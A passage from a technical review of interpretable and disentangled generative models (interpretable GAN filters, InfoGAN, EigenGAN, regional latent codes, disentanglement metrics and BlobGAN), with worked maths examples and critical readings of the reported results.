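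An outside test found a somewhat larger loss of accuracy. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *PICNN*, trained the compositional version of ResNet-18, another standard classifier, on three datasets. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points on animal photographs and 2.4 on STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and rose by 0.3 on CIFAR-10. Guo and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had little reason to tune this one carefully. They also object that someone still needs a post-hoc method to match the filters to concepts.

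### Sorting the filters of a trained generator

Li and colleagues applied the idea to two GANs. They trained a BigGAN on face photographs from FFHQ at 64 by 64 pixels, and a StyleGAN on celebrity faces from CelebA-HQ at 128 by 128. After this ordinary training, they chose a layer whose feature maps have 32 by 32 positions and fine-tuned each network with the new loss. Fine-tuning also changes the other layers, but the loss requires only the chosen layer's filters to be readable.

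Li and colleagues fine-tuned BigGAN's generator but trained a new discriminator from scratch, because a discriminator usually learns faster than the generator. For StyleGAN, they fine-tuned both the generator and the discriminator. They also added a ReLU after the chosen layer, because StyleGAN's activation functions let some negative values through.

A Gaussian mixture model sorts the filters into $C = 24$ groups. It treats the feature maps in each group as random variations on one average map. If $f_i^j$ is the map of filter $j$ for image $i$, the model gives the filter's maps over $N$ images the probability

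$$P(F^j) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \prod_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}\big(f_i^j;\, \mu_c,\, \sigma_c^2 I\big)$$

where $p_c$ is the share of filters in group $c$, $\mu_c$ is the group's average map and $\sigma_c$ its spread. Fitting the model yields these three quantities for every group, and each filter then joins the group to which it most probably belongs.

Suppose a layer has three filters and two groups, and each feature map is a strip of four positions that runs down the face. The eyes are at the upper two positions and the mouth is at the lower two. For one image, the maps are:

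- filter A: (4, 2, 0, 0)
- filter B: (2, 4, 0, 0)
- filter C: (0, 0, 1, 5)

Let the average maps be (3, 3, 0, 0) for group 1 and (0, 0, 1, 5) for group 2. The squared distance from A is $1 + 1 = 2$ to the average of group 1 and $16 + 4 + 1 + 25 = 46$ to the average of group 2. If the groups are equally common and have a spread of 1, the odds in favour of group 1 are $e^{(46-2)/2} = e^{22}$, or more than three billion to one. B joins A in group 1, and C forms group 2.

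The average map $\mu_c$ is the same for every image. The mixture therefore groups filters by where they are active on the grid, which works if the mouth is always in roughly the same place. The compositional classifier does not require this, because its correlations depend on whether two filters' maps change together from one image to the next.

### The loss and its parts

The mixture only describes the filters as they are. To change them, Li and colleagues minimise

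$$L = L_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda_0\Big[\sum_j P(q_j \mid F^j) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{real}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{interp}}\Big]$$

where $L_{\text{GAN}}$ is the usual contest with the discriminator, $q_j$ is the group of filter $j$, and the $\lambda$s are weights. The sum over $j$ serves to choose the groups, and the training procedure maximises it for that purpose. (As printed, the formula would also have the generator minimise this sum and so make the grouping less certain, which is presumably unintended.)

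The other two terms involve an energy-based model of the feature maps. Its central quantity is the score

$$g = \sum_{j}\sum_{c}\sum_{k} W_{jck}\, f^j_k\, \bar f^c_k$$

where $k$ runs over the 1,024 positions of the grid, $f^j_k$ is the activation of filter $j$ at position $k$, and $\bar f^c_k$ is the average activation there of the filters in group $c$. A higher score means a lower energy and a higher probability. With 512 filters and 24 groups, the model has about 12.6 million weights $W_{jck}$.

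$L_{\text{interp}}$ acts on these weights alone:

$$L_{\text{interp}} = -\sum_{j,k} W_{j q_j k} + \lambda_1 \sum_{j,k}\sum_{c \neq q_j} W_{jck}$$

Lowering this term makes $W$ positive between a filter and its own group and negative between a filter and any other group, with $\lambda_1 = 2/3$. Feature maps do not appear in the term, so it affects the generator only through $L_{\text{real}}$, the average negative log-probability of the generator's feature maps under the energy-based model. To lower $L_{\text{real}}$, the generator has to produce maps with a higher score, which, given the signs of $W$, means more overlap within groups and less between them.

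In the example with three filters, let each filter have weight $+1$ for its own group and $-1$ for the other. A and B each contribute $4 \times 3 + 2 \times 3 = 18$, and C contributes $1 + 25 = 26$. The maps of different groups do not overlap, so nothing is subtracted and the score is 62. Now let A also fire at the mouth, with the map (4, 2, 0, 2). The average of group 1 becomes (3, 3, 0, 1). A's overlap with its own group rises to 20, but A now overlaps with group 2 by 10, and C overlaps with group 1 by 5. The score falls to $20 + 18 + 26 - 10 - 5 = 49$, so training tends to remove the stray activation. Doubling every activation in the original maps would raise the score from 62 to 248 without making any filter clearer, so a high score alone is not evidence of readable filters.

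Li and colleagues introduce the energy-based model to protect realism, since forcing filters into groups could spoil the images. It can do this only indirectly, because it learns from the generator's feature maps, and only the discriminator receives photographs of real faces. Training compares the maps from random latent codes with those from codes that Langevin dynamics has moved towards higher probability, and adjusts $W$ to make the maps from random codes more likely. This moves the model's distribution towards the feature maps that the generator already produces.

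Training prioritizes readability early and realism later. $\lambda_3$ starts at 0.03 and falls by a factor of 10,000, over 500 batches for BigGAN and 1,000 for StyleGAN. Each update with the new loss is followed by 50 ordinary GAN updates for BigGAN and 100 for StyleGAN.

### What the filters came to represent

After fine-tuning, the 512 filters represented 11 concepts, an average of about 47 filters per concept. There were 24 groups, so either several groups represented the same concept or some remained almost empty. With more groups, the filters divided the face into finer parts, so the number of groups $C$ partly determines which concepts the filters represent.

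The method separates the parts but does not name them, so a person has to name them from the feature maps. *GAN Dissection* (2018) automates the naming for ordinary generators, but needs a segmentation network trained on labelled objects. Li and colleagues avoid such labels because, they argue, the labels reflect how people understand images and may not match what the GAN represents.

The evidence that each filter draws a single part is mostly visual. The published pictures show several filters that each cover the same part across different faces. Li and colleagues do not report the entropy measure from the compositional classifier, although it would have shown how many of the 512 filters are consistent. Even that classifier had a few filters without clear meaning. The numerical tests of the generator concern whole groups of filters, which a user would manipulate in practice.

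### Swapping parts between faces

To swap the mouths of two generated faces, one runs the generator on both latent codes up to the readable layer, exchanges the feature maps of the mouth filters, and then runs the later layers to produce both images. The tests of the AND-OR generator did not include this kind of intervention.

Li and colleagues compare their swaps with two methods that work on unmodified generators. *Spatially Controllable Image Synthesis with Internal Representation Collaging* (Suzuki, Koyama and colleagues, 2018) copies the activations of all filters within a region that the user marks. The filters don't have to be interpretable, because the user shows where the part is.

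Collins, Bala and colleagues (2020), in *Editing in Style*, instead look for parts in an already trained StyleGAN. They cluster the positions in a 32-by-32 layer by their activations, and the clusters match eyes, noses and mouths without any special training. They then use the clusters to compute how much each filter contributes to each part. To transfer a mouth from one face to another, they copy the scale settings of the filters most closely tied to mouths. A scale setting multiplies a filter's whole feature map, so the edit also changes any other place where the filter is active.

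In a user study, volunteers saw a face with a swapped part and chose which of four images the part had come from. The study had three tasks (mouth, eyes and chin), each with 200 pairs of images and ten volunteers.

A second test measured how far a swap disturbs the rest of the face. Li and colleagues drew outlines of the parts by hand on 100 generated images and computed, for each part,

$$\text{Locality} = \frac{\text{Out-MSE}}{\text{In-MSE}}$$

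In-MSE is the average squared change in colour of the pixels inside the outline, and Out-MSE is the same average for those outside it. A lower ratio of Out-MSE to In-MSE is better. For example, if In-MSE is 50 and Out-MSE is 2, the ratio is 0.04.

| Method | Mouth, correct | Eyes, correct | Chin, correct | Mouth, locality | Eyes, locality | Chin, locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing scale settings (Collins) | 37.9% | 34.6% | – | 1.365 | 0.975 | – |
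| Copying a marked region (Suzuki) | 56.0% | 45.4% | 46.4% | 0.187 | 0.129 | 0.058 |
| Interpretable StyleGAN | 83.6% | 63.7% | 81.7% | 0.061 | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| Interpretable BigGAN | 89.6% | 82.1% | 92.3% | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.031 |

Guessing would give 25%. If volunteers guessed whenever they could not see the answer, they recognised about 78% of StyleGAN's mouth swaps, compared with 41% for the better baseline and 17% for the other. The gaps are too large to be an accident of 200 pairs. (The printed chin score for StyleGAN, 81.67%, cannot be an average of ten people answering 200 questions each, which would be a multiple of 0.05%. A few answers may be missing.)

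The locality ratios were also two to seven times lower than those of the better baseline. However, they make the swaps look cleaner than they are, because the area outside a part is much larger than the part. If a mouth covered 3% of the image, for example, StyleGAN's ratio of 0.061 would mean that the total squared change outside the mouth was about twice the total inside it, though spread so thinly that it might be hard to see.

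BigGAN scores better than StyleGAN for mouths and eyes, but this may have little to do with its filters. Its images are only 64 pixels wide, so its readable layer is one doubling of resolution away from the final image, while StyleGAN's is two doublings away. A local change can spread less when fewer layers follow it.

Neither baseline isolates the effect of the new loss. The obvious control would use the clusters of Collins and colleagues to find the mouth filters of the same StyleGAN before fine-tuning, then swap the feature maps of these filters. If this worked nearly as well, most of the advantage would come from exchanging whole maps rather than from training the filters. The scale-setting method is also at a disadvantage in the user study. Collins and colleagues note that its changes can be subtle, and that it allows some change elsewhere to keep the face natural. Volunteers will identify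 the source of a mouth more easily when the edit is bold.

Li and colleagues also swapped whole faces and used ArcFace, a face recognition network, to check whether the result and the source showed the same person. ArcFace matched 90.25% of 2,000 pairs, compared with 89.20% for FSGAN, the best of three specialised face-swapping methods. The difference is 21 pairs and could easily be chance. All four methods worked on images from Li and colleagues' own interpretable StyleGAN, which may favour their method. A method can also score higher by copying more of the source face, because the test does not measure how much of the replaced face's pose or expression survives.

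### The cost in image quality

Fine-tuning raised StyleGAN's FID from 12.86 to 18.81 and BigGAN's from 41.81 to 56.74, with each score based on 50,000 generated images. Li and colleagues say the constraint reduced realism "a bit", which seems too mild for increases of 46% and 36%. Chance and sample-size bias are unlikely to explain gaps of 6 and 15 points between scores that used the same data and number of images.

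It is less clear how much of the increase the readable filters caused. The fine-tuned BigGAN also had a new discriminator, and the fine-tuned StyleGAN had an extra ReLU that discards every negative value in the layer. Either change could have harmed the images even without the new loss. Continuing the training with the same changes but with $\lambda_0$ set to zero would have separated their effect from that of the loss, but Li and colleagues report no such run.

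The two GANs were not strong to begin with. An FID of 41.81 is high for 64-pixel faces. Heusel and colleagues obtained 12.5 with the much older DCGAN, though on a different set of celebrity faces, so the comparison is rough. The experiments therefore do not show how the constraint would affect a generator near the best quality of 2022.

The loss of image quality also affects every image the network makes, whether or not anyone edits it. A post-hoc method reduces the quality of only the edited images, so a user who edits one image in a hundred would lose very little. Collins and colleagues measured an FID of 4.4 before editing and 5.4 after it for faces, and 2.8 and 4.5 for bedrooms. Li and colleagues give no FID for swapped faces, so the two methods can't be compared on edited images.

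Li and colleagues used Langevin dynamics to try to repair some of the damage after training, by moving latent codes towards feature maps to which the energy-based model assigns higher probability. In the examples they show, distorted faces become more natural. Over 50,000 images, however, the FID got slightly worse, rising from 18.81 to 19.42 for StyleGAN and from 56.74 to 57.72 for BigGAN.

Li and colleagues take this as a sign that realism is hard to measure automatically. Results from Collins and colleagues give some support to this view, since a blending method that produced visibly misshapen noses had the same FID as their own edits. But there are at least two other explanations. The energy-based model has learned what is typical of the generator, not of photographs, so a more probable feature map need not give a more realistic face. Moving codes towards high probability may also make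 the faces more alike, and FID penalises a loss of variety even when each image looks better.

The same procedure can smooth a face after a swap by adjusting both latent codes until the exchanged maps fit together. Changing a code can alter any part of the face, however, so the smoothing weakens the control the swap was meant to give.

### Aligned faces, shapes and later work

All the experiments use faces, which are centred and nearly the same size in both datasets. The Gaussian mixture relies on this regularity because it compares each feature map with a fixed average map. If beds appear in different places across images, a filter that draws them has no typical position, and the mixture may put it in a wrong or meaningless group. The two classifiers did learn parts of animals in many poses, so the underlying idea isn't limited to aligned images. The post-hoc editing methods also work on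 more varied images. Collins and colleagues transferred beds between rooms seen from very different angles, and Suzuki and colleagues edited dogs and flowers as well as faces.

Swaps change the shape of a part but not its colour. In StyleGAN, the style settings of the later, higher-resolution layers mostly determine colour, and the constraint does not apply to those layers. A mouth swapped in from another face therefore brings its shape but keeps the original face's lipstick colour. Changing the colour requires using the style settings, which the fine-tuning does not make easier to interpret.

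There seems to be no independent replication of the interpretable GAN. Li and colleagues link to code for one of the competing face-swapping methods but not for their own, which makes replication harder. The closest substitute is Guo and colleagues' test of the related classifier. Meanwhile, post-hoc methods have continued to find parts in generators that were not trained to have them. *PandA* (2022) finds parts in the feature maps of five ordinary GANs and uses them to edit local regions and remove objects, without retraining the generator.

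## Latent codes trained to control one factor each: InfoGAN and EigenGAN

The filters of the interpretable GAN control localized parts of the image, such as a mouth. Age, pose and lighting change most of the image, so they fit more naturally in the latent code, where a single entry can influence every pixel. Ordinary GAN training doesn't give the entries separate meanings, because the loss depends only on the finished images. InfoGAN addresses this by adding a term to the loss, and EigenGAN by changing the generator's architecture.

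### InfoGAN: recovering the code from the image

*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) divides the latent code into ordinary noise $z$ and a few reserved entries $c$. A generator could produce good images while ignoring $c$, so InfoGAN adds a network $Q$ that estimates $c$ from the finished image. Training adjusts both $Q$ and the generator to make this estimate more accurate.

The quantity to raise is the mutual information between $c$ and the image $x$:

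$$I(c;x) = H(c) - H(c \mid x)$$

$H(c)$ is the entropy of $c$, which measures the uncertainty about $c$ before one sees the image, and $H(c \mid x)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The remaining uncertainty depends on the exact probability $P(c \mid x)$ of each code given the image, which is hard to compute for a neural generator. Chen and colleagues put the estimate $Q(c \mid x)$ in its place, which gives a lower bound:

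$$L_I = \mathbb{E}[\log Q(c \mid x)] + H(c) \;\le\; I(c;x)$$

The gap between the two sides is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between $P$ and $Q$, which measures how much the two distributions differ. This divergence is never negative, so the bound holds for any $Q$ and becomes exact when $Q$ equals $P$. The full objective subtracts $\lambda L_I$ from the usual GAN objective, and both the generator and $Q$ minimise the result.

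Suppose $c$ takes one of ten equally likely values. Its entropy is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. If $Q$ gives every value a probability of 0.1, whatever the image, then $L_I = \ln 0.1 + 2.30 = 0$. If $Q$ always gives the correct value a probability of 0.9, then $L_I = \ln 0.9 + 2.30 \approx 2.20$. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the bound $L_I$ quickly reached its maximum of 2.30. Chen and colleagues also trained $Q$ alongside an ordinary GAN, whose generator was not rewarded for raising $L_I$, and $Q$ recovered almost no information about $c$.

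The digit generator received one ten-valued entry, two continuous entries between −1 and 1, and 62 noise variables. After training, the ten-valued entry mostly determined which digit appeared. Once a person had matched each value to a digit, $Q$ could classify digits with a 5% error rate, although training had used no labels. One continuous entry tilted the digit and the other changed its width, while details such as stroke thickness changed with them so that the digit still looked natural.

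For celebrity faces, at 32 by 32 pixels, the generator had ten entries with ten possible values each. The pictures show control over the direction of the head, glasses, the amount of hair, and expression from stern to happy. Chen and colleagues don't count how many of the ten entries had a clear meaning, and they don't measure image quality (FID appeared a year later). The extra computation is small because $Q$ shares its convolutional layers with the discriminator.

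The results for computer-rendered faces need more caution. The pictures show entries for horizontal angle, elevation, lighting and the width of the face. For each factor, Chen and colleagues chose, out of five runs, the result most similar to an earlier supervised method's. They also used different training settings for angle, elevation and lighting, so the pictures do not establish that any one network separated all of these. Choosing among the runs also required a person who already knew which factor to look for.

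### Why images alone cannot determine the code

The InfoGAN bound favours entries that $Q$ can recover, but a mixture of factors can be as easy to recover as the factors themselves. Suppose a generator of simple rooms takes the wall colour from $z_1$ and the floor colour from $z_2$, two independent standard normal variables. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives

$$a = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad b = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

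Both new variables are normal with mean 0 and variance $(1+1)/2 = 1$. They are jointly normal and their covariance is $(1-1)/2 = 0$, so they are independent.

A second generator could receive $a$ and $b$, undo the rotation in its first layer, and then compute what the first generator computes. It would produce the same images with the same probabilities, so no discriminator could distinguish the two generators. The mutual information between code and image would also be the same, because $(a, b)$ and $(z_1, z_2)$ determine each other. But raising $a$ from 0 to 1 raises both $z_1$ and $z_2$ by about 0.71, so the wall and the floor change colour together.

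Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this problem is general. Take any code $z$ with two or more independent entries and a probability density. There are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, while

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

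at almost every point $u$. Every entry of the new code therefore depends on every entry of the old one. A method that receives only images cannot tell which code produced them, so the representation it learns must be entangled with respect to at least one of the two.

The normal distribution makes the example easy because it looks the same from every angle, but the theorem does not need this symmetry. Locatello and colleagues point out that the theorem also covers uniform distributions, such as those of InfoGAN's continuous entries. One can convert each uniform number to a normal one, rotate the pair, and convert back.

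The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible generator and dataset. A method could still succeed in practice if it has an inductive bias, which is a built-in preference for some solutions over others, and if the preferred solutions match the way the data arose. An architecture can provide such a bias by making the rotated generator impossible or harder to learn, but the same bias may match one dataset and not another.

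The theorem does not apply when labels are available, because they add information that the images alone do not contain. If a person records the wall colour of each room, $z_1$ alone predicts the recorded colour but $a$ alone does not, so the two generators are no longer equivalent.

### EigenGAN: a separate subspace in each layer

He, Kan and Shan (2021), in *EigenGAN*, rely on architecture alone. StyleGAN sends settings derived from one vector $w$ to every layer, whereas each layer of EigenGAN has its own independent random numbers. The generator has six layers for images of 256 by 256 pixels, and each layer receives six numbers, $z_i = (z_{i1}, \dots, z_{i6})$. These select a point in a small subspace:

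$$\phi_i = U_i L_i z_i + \mu_i$$

The six columns of $U_i$ are directions in the space of the layer's feature maps. A penalty on $\lVert U_i^{T}U_i - I\rVert^2$ keeps them perpendicular and of length 1. $L_i$ is a diagonal matrix of importances, which set how far each direction can move the features, and $\mu_i$ is the centre. The layer passes $\phi_i$ through a small convolution, adds the result to the feature maps from the previous layer, and doubles their resolution. Ordinary noise enters before the first layer to supply variation that the 36 controlled numbers do not cover.

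In a toy layer with three features, let the directions be $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, with importances 5 and 1 and centre 0. The numbers $z = (1, -2)$ give $\phi = (3, 4, -2)$. Raising the first number to 2 gives $(6, 8, -2)$, which leaves the second direction's contribution unchanged.

This structure excludes some of the rotations that the theorem describes. A number that enters at the last layer can't share control of the pose with one that enters earlier, because most of the face's geometry is fixed before the last layer. Within a layer, the requirement that directions be perpendicular excludes other rotations. Rotating the toy layer's code by 45 degrees would require the directions $(5u_1 + u_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(5u_1 - u_2)/\sqrt2$, which aren't perpendicular because their dot product is $(25-1)/2 = 12$. If the two importances were equal, the dot product would be 0 and the rotation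 would be possible.

He and colleagues prove a version of this for a generator with a single linear layer, $x = ULz + \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$. When the model fits the data best, the columns of $U$ are the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Probabilistic PCA, the older model without these constraints on $U$ and $L$, leaves the rotation undetermined. In tests on artificial data with five or ten dimensions, adversarial training found directions whose cosine similarity to the principal components was 0.87 to 1.00. For five or ten directions in 20-dimensional data, the similarity fell to between 0.72 and 0.84.

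The proof does not cover the full generator, where later nonlinear layers can recombine the directions. Even in the linear case, the directions are those of greatest variation, which may not be concepts a person would name.

#### What the directions came to control

On celebrity faces, the factors did separate roughly by depth. Counting from the noise towards the image, the published examples include:

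| Layer | Factors found |
|---|---|
| 1 | facial hair at one extreme, a hat at the other |
| 2 | side of the hair together with the orientation of the background texture |
| 3 | fringe, position of the body, age and gender |
| 4 | pose, smile, face shape |
| 5 | hair colour, lighting, lipstick colour |
| 6 | overall hue |

The directions in the late layers are the easiest to name. He et al. report that single directions in the early layers tend to mix several attributes, and they mark some of these directions as uninterpretable.

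To check the names, they computed the share of the information in a CelebA label that a single number carries:

$$\frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)}{H(Y)}$$

where $Y$ is the label, assigned by a trained classifier, and $Z$ is the number. If half the faces have an attribute and $Z$ allows one to predict it correctly 90% of the time, the share is about 53%. In the conference version, *EigenGAN* (2021), the number for smiling carries 81% of the information in "smiling" and the one for gender carries 89% of that in "gender". The gender number also carries 87% of "lipstick" and 80% of "make-up". These labels go together in the photographs, so the test cannot tell which of them the direction represents.

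The percentages probably overstate how much a number controls in ordinary images. He et al. drew $Z$ evenly from −4.5 to 4.5, so a third of the values were beyond ±3. Only about 0.3% of values lie that far out in the standard normal distribution used for training, and extreme values tend to produce extreme faces.

EigenGAN did not clearly outperform SeFa, a method that looks for directions in an already trained StyleGAN. EigenGAN scored 57% to SeFa's 49% for gender, 33% to 49% for glasses, 55% to 52% for smiling, and 38% to 18% for black hair. The two methods use different generators, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of EigenGAN's subspaces.

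A better test of the subspaces is to remove them and add the random numbers directly to the feature maps. In the published pictures, the numbers then cause only minor changes and the initial noise controls most of the image, the reverse of what happens in EigenGAN. How the subspaces affect image quality is unknown, because He and colleagues do not report an FID for either version.

The factors reportedly vary between training runs. Gender and pose sometimes have separate directions and sometimes share one. Glasses, which are rare in the photographs, sometimes have no direction.

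### Tying an entry to a region

Human concepts often correspond to a particular part of an image, and a designer can build this assumption into the generator. *Where and What?* (Zhu, Xu and Tao, 2021) restricts each entry of the code to a region of the feature maps. The region is a soft rectangle, or an average of several, and the network learns the position and size of each rectangle.

To choose the rows of a rectangle, the network computes two vectors that rise gradually from 0 to 1. In a grid with six rows, let these be $(0,0,1,1,1,1)$ and $(0,0,0,0,1,1)$. Multiplying the first by one minus the second gives $(0,0,1,1,0,0)$, which selects rows three and four. The columns work the same way, and the product of the two selections is the mask $\Pi$. The layer then computes

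$$\Gamma \odot (1 - \Pi) + \hat\Gamma \odot \Pi$$

where $\Gamma$ are the incoming feature maps, $\hat\Gamma$ are the same maps after the entry has rescaled them, and $\odot$ multiplies position by position. Outside the mask, the entry has no effect at this layer, although later convolutions can spread the change. On faces, the masks for hair covered the upper part of the image and those for the direction of the head covered most of it.

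Zhu and colleagues combine the mask with a modified InfoGAN loss. They generate two images whose codes differ in one entry, and the network $Q$ estimates both codes. The loss requires both estimates to be accurate for the changed entry, but only their average to match the true value for each unchanged entry. If an unchanged entry is 0 and the estimates are 0.4 and −0.4, the errors cancel and the loss for that entry is zero. The generator can therefore reduce the loss most by making variation along single entries easy to recognise.

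Their argument for this is that human vision distinguishes between sets of axes that are statistically equivalent. They took a generator with separate entries for wall and floor colour, rotated the two axes, and used the image classifier VGG-16 to add up the visual differences between neighbouring images along the new axes. The total was lowest when one axis changed only the wall colour and the other only the floor colour. Since VGG-16 learned its features from labelled photographs, this measure includes some human judgement.

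The face experiments compare the same generator trained with and without each addition, a comparison missing from EigenGAN. In the table, "path length" is the total visual difference along the entries, and lower is better.

| Version | FID, CelebA | FID, FFHQ | Path length, CelebA | Path length, FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN loss only | 6.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 | 33.4 |
| With the modified loss | 6.2 | 13.8 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
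| With the mask | 5.9 | 16.4 | 9.9 | 20.4 |
| With both | 6.0 | 13.5 | 8.1 | 18.7 |

The additions barely reduced image quality on CelebA at 128 by 128 pixels, but both together raised the FID by 23% on FFHQ at 512 by 512. The size of that increase is uncertain because it depends heavily on tuning. The FID on FFHQ was 23.7 when the weight on the modified loss was ten times smaller, and 16.0 when it was ten times larger. On rendered scenes with a single object, the FID was 9.2, compared with 2.9 for InfoGAN. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the small training set of 10,000 images may be the reason.

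A regional bias also has to fit the data. The dSprites dataset contains simple shapes that differ in size, orientation and position. A shape can be anywhere in the image, so these factors have no fixed region. Zhu and colleagues omitted the mask for this dataset because it lowered their score from 83.5 to 81.5. That drop is small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was five to seven points.

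### Measuring disentanglement

The scores for dSprites come from one of several measures that need to know the true factors of every image, which is why researchers usually apply them to artificial datasets. Locatello and colleagues compared six:

- The BetaVAE score holds one factor fixed while the others vary, and measures how accurately a linear classifier identifies the fixed factor from the code.
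- The FactorVAE score does the same with a majority vote, which corrects some weaknesses of the classifier. Zhu and colleagues used this one.
- The mutual information gap (MIG) is the difference between the information that the best and second-best entries carry about a factor.
- Modularity measures whether each entry depends on only one factor.
- DCI disentanglement asks a similar question, but uses the importance of each entry for predicting the factors.
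- The SAP score compares the prediction errors of the two best entries for each factor.

In the rotated room example, one entry of the original code carries all the information about wall colour and the other carries none, so the gap is as large as possible. After the 45-degree rotation, both entries carry the same amount and the gap is zero.

Modularity alone doesn't make a code readable. If two entries both control size and nothing else, the code is perfectly modular, but a person has to change both entries to control size fully. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *EAD-GAN*, therefore also require compactness, which means that a single entry encodes each factor. This is one reason the measures can give different results. Locatello and colleagues found that all the measures except modularity correlated with one another, strongly on some datasets and mildly on others. In the longer version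 of their paper, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), they conclude that the measures differ systematically in what they count as disentangled.

InfoGAN does little better than an ordinary VAE on dSprites, as measured by the FactorVAE score. Zhu and colleagues list 65.4 for InfoGAN, 63 for the VAE, and 82.2 for a VAE whose training penalises dependence between entries of the latent code.

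Locatello and colleagues tested how reliable such methods are by training more than 12,000 models, using six kinds of VAE, seven datasets, six strengths of the disentangling term and 50 random starts for each combination. The random start and the strength of the disentangling term seemed to matter more than the method. They found no dependable way to identify the good models without knowing the true factors, even when they reused settings that had worked on another dataset. They tested no GANs, but InfoGAN and EigenGAN also vary between runs, so people who use them face a similar problem.

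Path length is meant to select models without labels. Zhu and colleagues computed it for 1,800 of these VAEs, all trained on dSprites. Its rank correlation with the supervised measures was only 0.15 to 0.49, because a model can score well by encoding just a few of the factors. The correlation rose to between 0.45 and 0.72 when they kept only models with more than four active entries. However, this cut-off suits dSprites because it has five factors, and a user would not know the number of factors in ordinary photographs.

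A more specific bias can fix in advance which factor each entry controls. Liu and colleagues reserve entries for rotation, horizontal and vertical zoom, and horizontal and vertical shift. During training, they apply a transformation to an image, and an encoder estimates its pose before and after. The loss penalizes any mismatch between the known transformation and the difference between the two estimates. On dSprites, the method reached a MIG of 0.59 and a DCI score of 0.96, compared with 0.37 and 0.71 for the best earlier methods. dSprites suits the method unusually well because most of the dataset's factors are transformations that Liu and colleagues built in.

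No comparable formula exists for a smile or for age. A recoverable code, perpendicular directions and a regional mask don't guarantee that an entry will match the human concept, or that it will do so again in the next training run. Some concepts can be correctly divided into factors in more than one way. Zhu and colleagues give the example of colour, which can be described by amounts of red, green and blue or by hue, saturation and brightness. Without labels, a method has no information about which description its user wants.

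## Building a scene from separate regions: BlobGAN and SemanticStyleGAN

The masks that Zhu and colleagues put on the latent code stay in the same part of the grid for every image, so they cannot adjust when a bed is in a different place. *BlobGAN* (Epstein, Park and colleagues, 2022) generates the regions as well as the image. Its generator first lays out a room as a list of soft ellipses, called blobs, and then generates the image from that list. SemanticStyleGAN, published a few months earlier, builds a face from separately generated parts such as hair and eyes, but needs training photographs in which those parts are outlined.

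### From noise to a painted room

In BlobGAN, an eight-layer layout network turns 512 random numbers into a fixed number of blobs. Five numbers set each blob's place and shape: two for its centre and one each for size, aspect ratio and angle. Each blob also has a structure vector and a style vector, which determine what appears there. In the bedroom model, these vectors have 768 and 512 entries with no individual labels, so a person can directly interpret only five of a blob's 1,285 numbers.

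A blob is most opaque at its centre and fades outwards. Its opacity at point $x$ is

$$o(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(s - d(x)\big)$$

where the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-u})$, converts any number $u$ into a value between 0 and 1. The size is $s$, and $d(x)$ is the squared distance from the centre, adjusted for the ellipse's shape and divided by 0.02. For a round blob with $s = 1.35$, the opacity is 0.79 at the centre. A tenth of the image's width away, $d = 0.01/0.02 = 0.5$ and the opacity is 0.70. At three tenths it is 0.04. Lowering $s$ to −10 makes the blob practically invisible everywhere, so a user can remove it by changing one number.

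Blobs overlap, and the generator has to decide which one is in front. It uses opacity layering, which graphics programs call alpha compositing. With $k$ blobs numbered from back to front, blob $i$ receives the weight

$$\alpha_i = o_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{k} (1 - o_j)$$

Suppose two blobs cover a point. The front blob has an opacity of 0.7, so its weight is 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for everything behind it. The second blob has an opacity of 0.5, so it gets half of that, 0.15. The background always has an opacity of 1, so it gets the remaining 0.15. The feature vector at this point is the weighted average of the three vectors. If the two blobs changed places, the weights from front to back would be 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15.

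The averaged structure vectors fill a 16-by-16 grid, which replaces the fixed grid that a style-based generator normally starts from. The averaged style vectors fill other grids, up to 256 by 256, that rescale the feature maps at each layer. StyleGAN2, the 2020 revision of StyleGAN, applies the same rescaling across the whole image, whereas BlobGAN can rescale the features of the bed and the window differently. The discriminator is unchanged and receives only finished images.

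### How blobs came to match objects

The training loss has no term for beds or windows. Epstein and colleagues attribute the match between blobs and objects to the architecture. All points inside a blob share one vector, which favours regions with similar properties, and convolutions pass information mainly between neighbouring points, so the object has to appear near its blob. During training they also shift each blob by up to about 10 pixels and slightly change its angle and size, which discourages solutions that depend on exact placement. A version trained without these changes reached a similar FID but was slightly harder to edit.

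Two other attempts to separate the objects backfired. Randomly swapping styles between rooms harmed training, because not every style suits every layout. Deleting random blobs led the network to spread objects over several blobs, because some objects have to be there (most kitchens have a refrigerator).

Epstein and colleagues tested what each blob does by removing it and using a segmentation network, which labels every pixel with a class, to see what had disappeared. Removing most blobs affected only a few classes. This tests the blobs directly, but the paper shows the result only as a plot of correlations, with no summary number, so it is hard to compare with other designs.

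Each blob's centre also tends to stay in a particular area across random images, and it is unclear whether this comes from the training photographs or from the model's design. In a model trained on kitchens, living rooms and dining rooms together, one blob represented tables, and its feature vector determined whether a coffee table, a kitchen island or a dining table appeared.

### Moving and removing furniture

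In the published pictures, shifting a blob's centre moves a bed or a dresser, and copying a blob produces a second ceiling fan. Removing the bed's blob leaves a convincing bedroom without a bed, although such rooms are extremely rare in the training set. Swapping style vectors between two rooms changes the bedsheets or the artwork. Epstein and colleagues started all these edits from images they had pulled towards the average room, a common way to trade variety for quality, so typical results may look worse.

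Edits that ignore the rest of the room work less well. When Epstein and colleagues forced the position and size of one room's bed onto another random room, the results had an FID of 10.88, compared with 3.43 for unedited bedrooms. The FID fell to 7.12 when they first searched for a latent code whose layout already nearly matched. The object's pixels before and after the transfer overlapped by 60% for beds, but only 27% for windows and 13% for paintings, even with the search.

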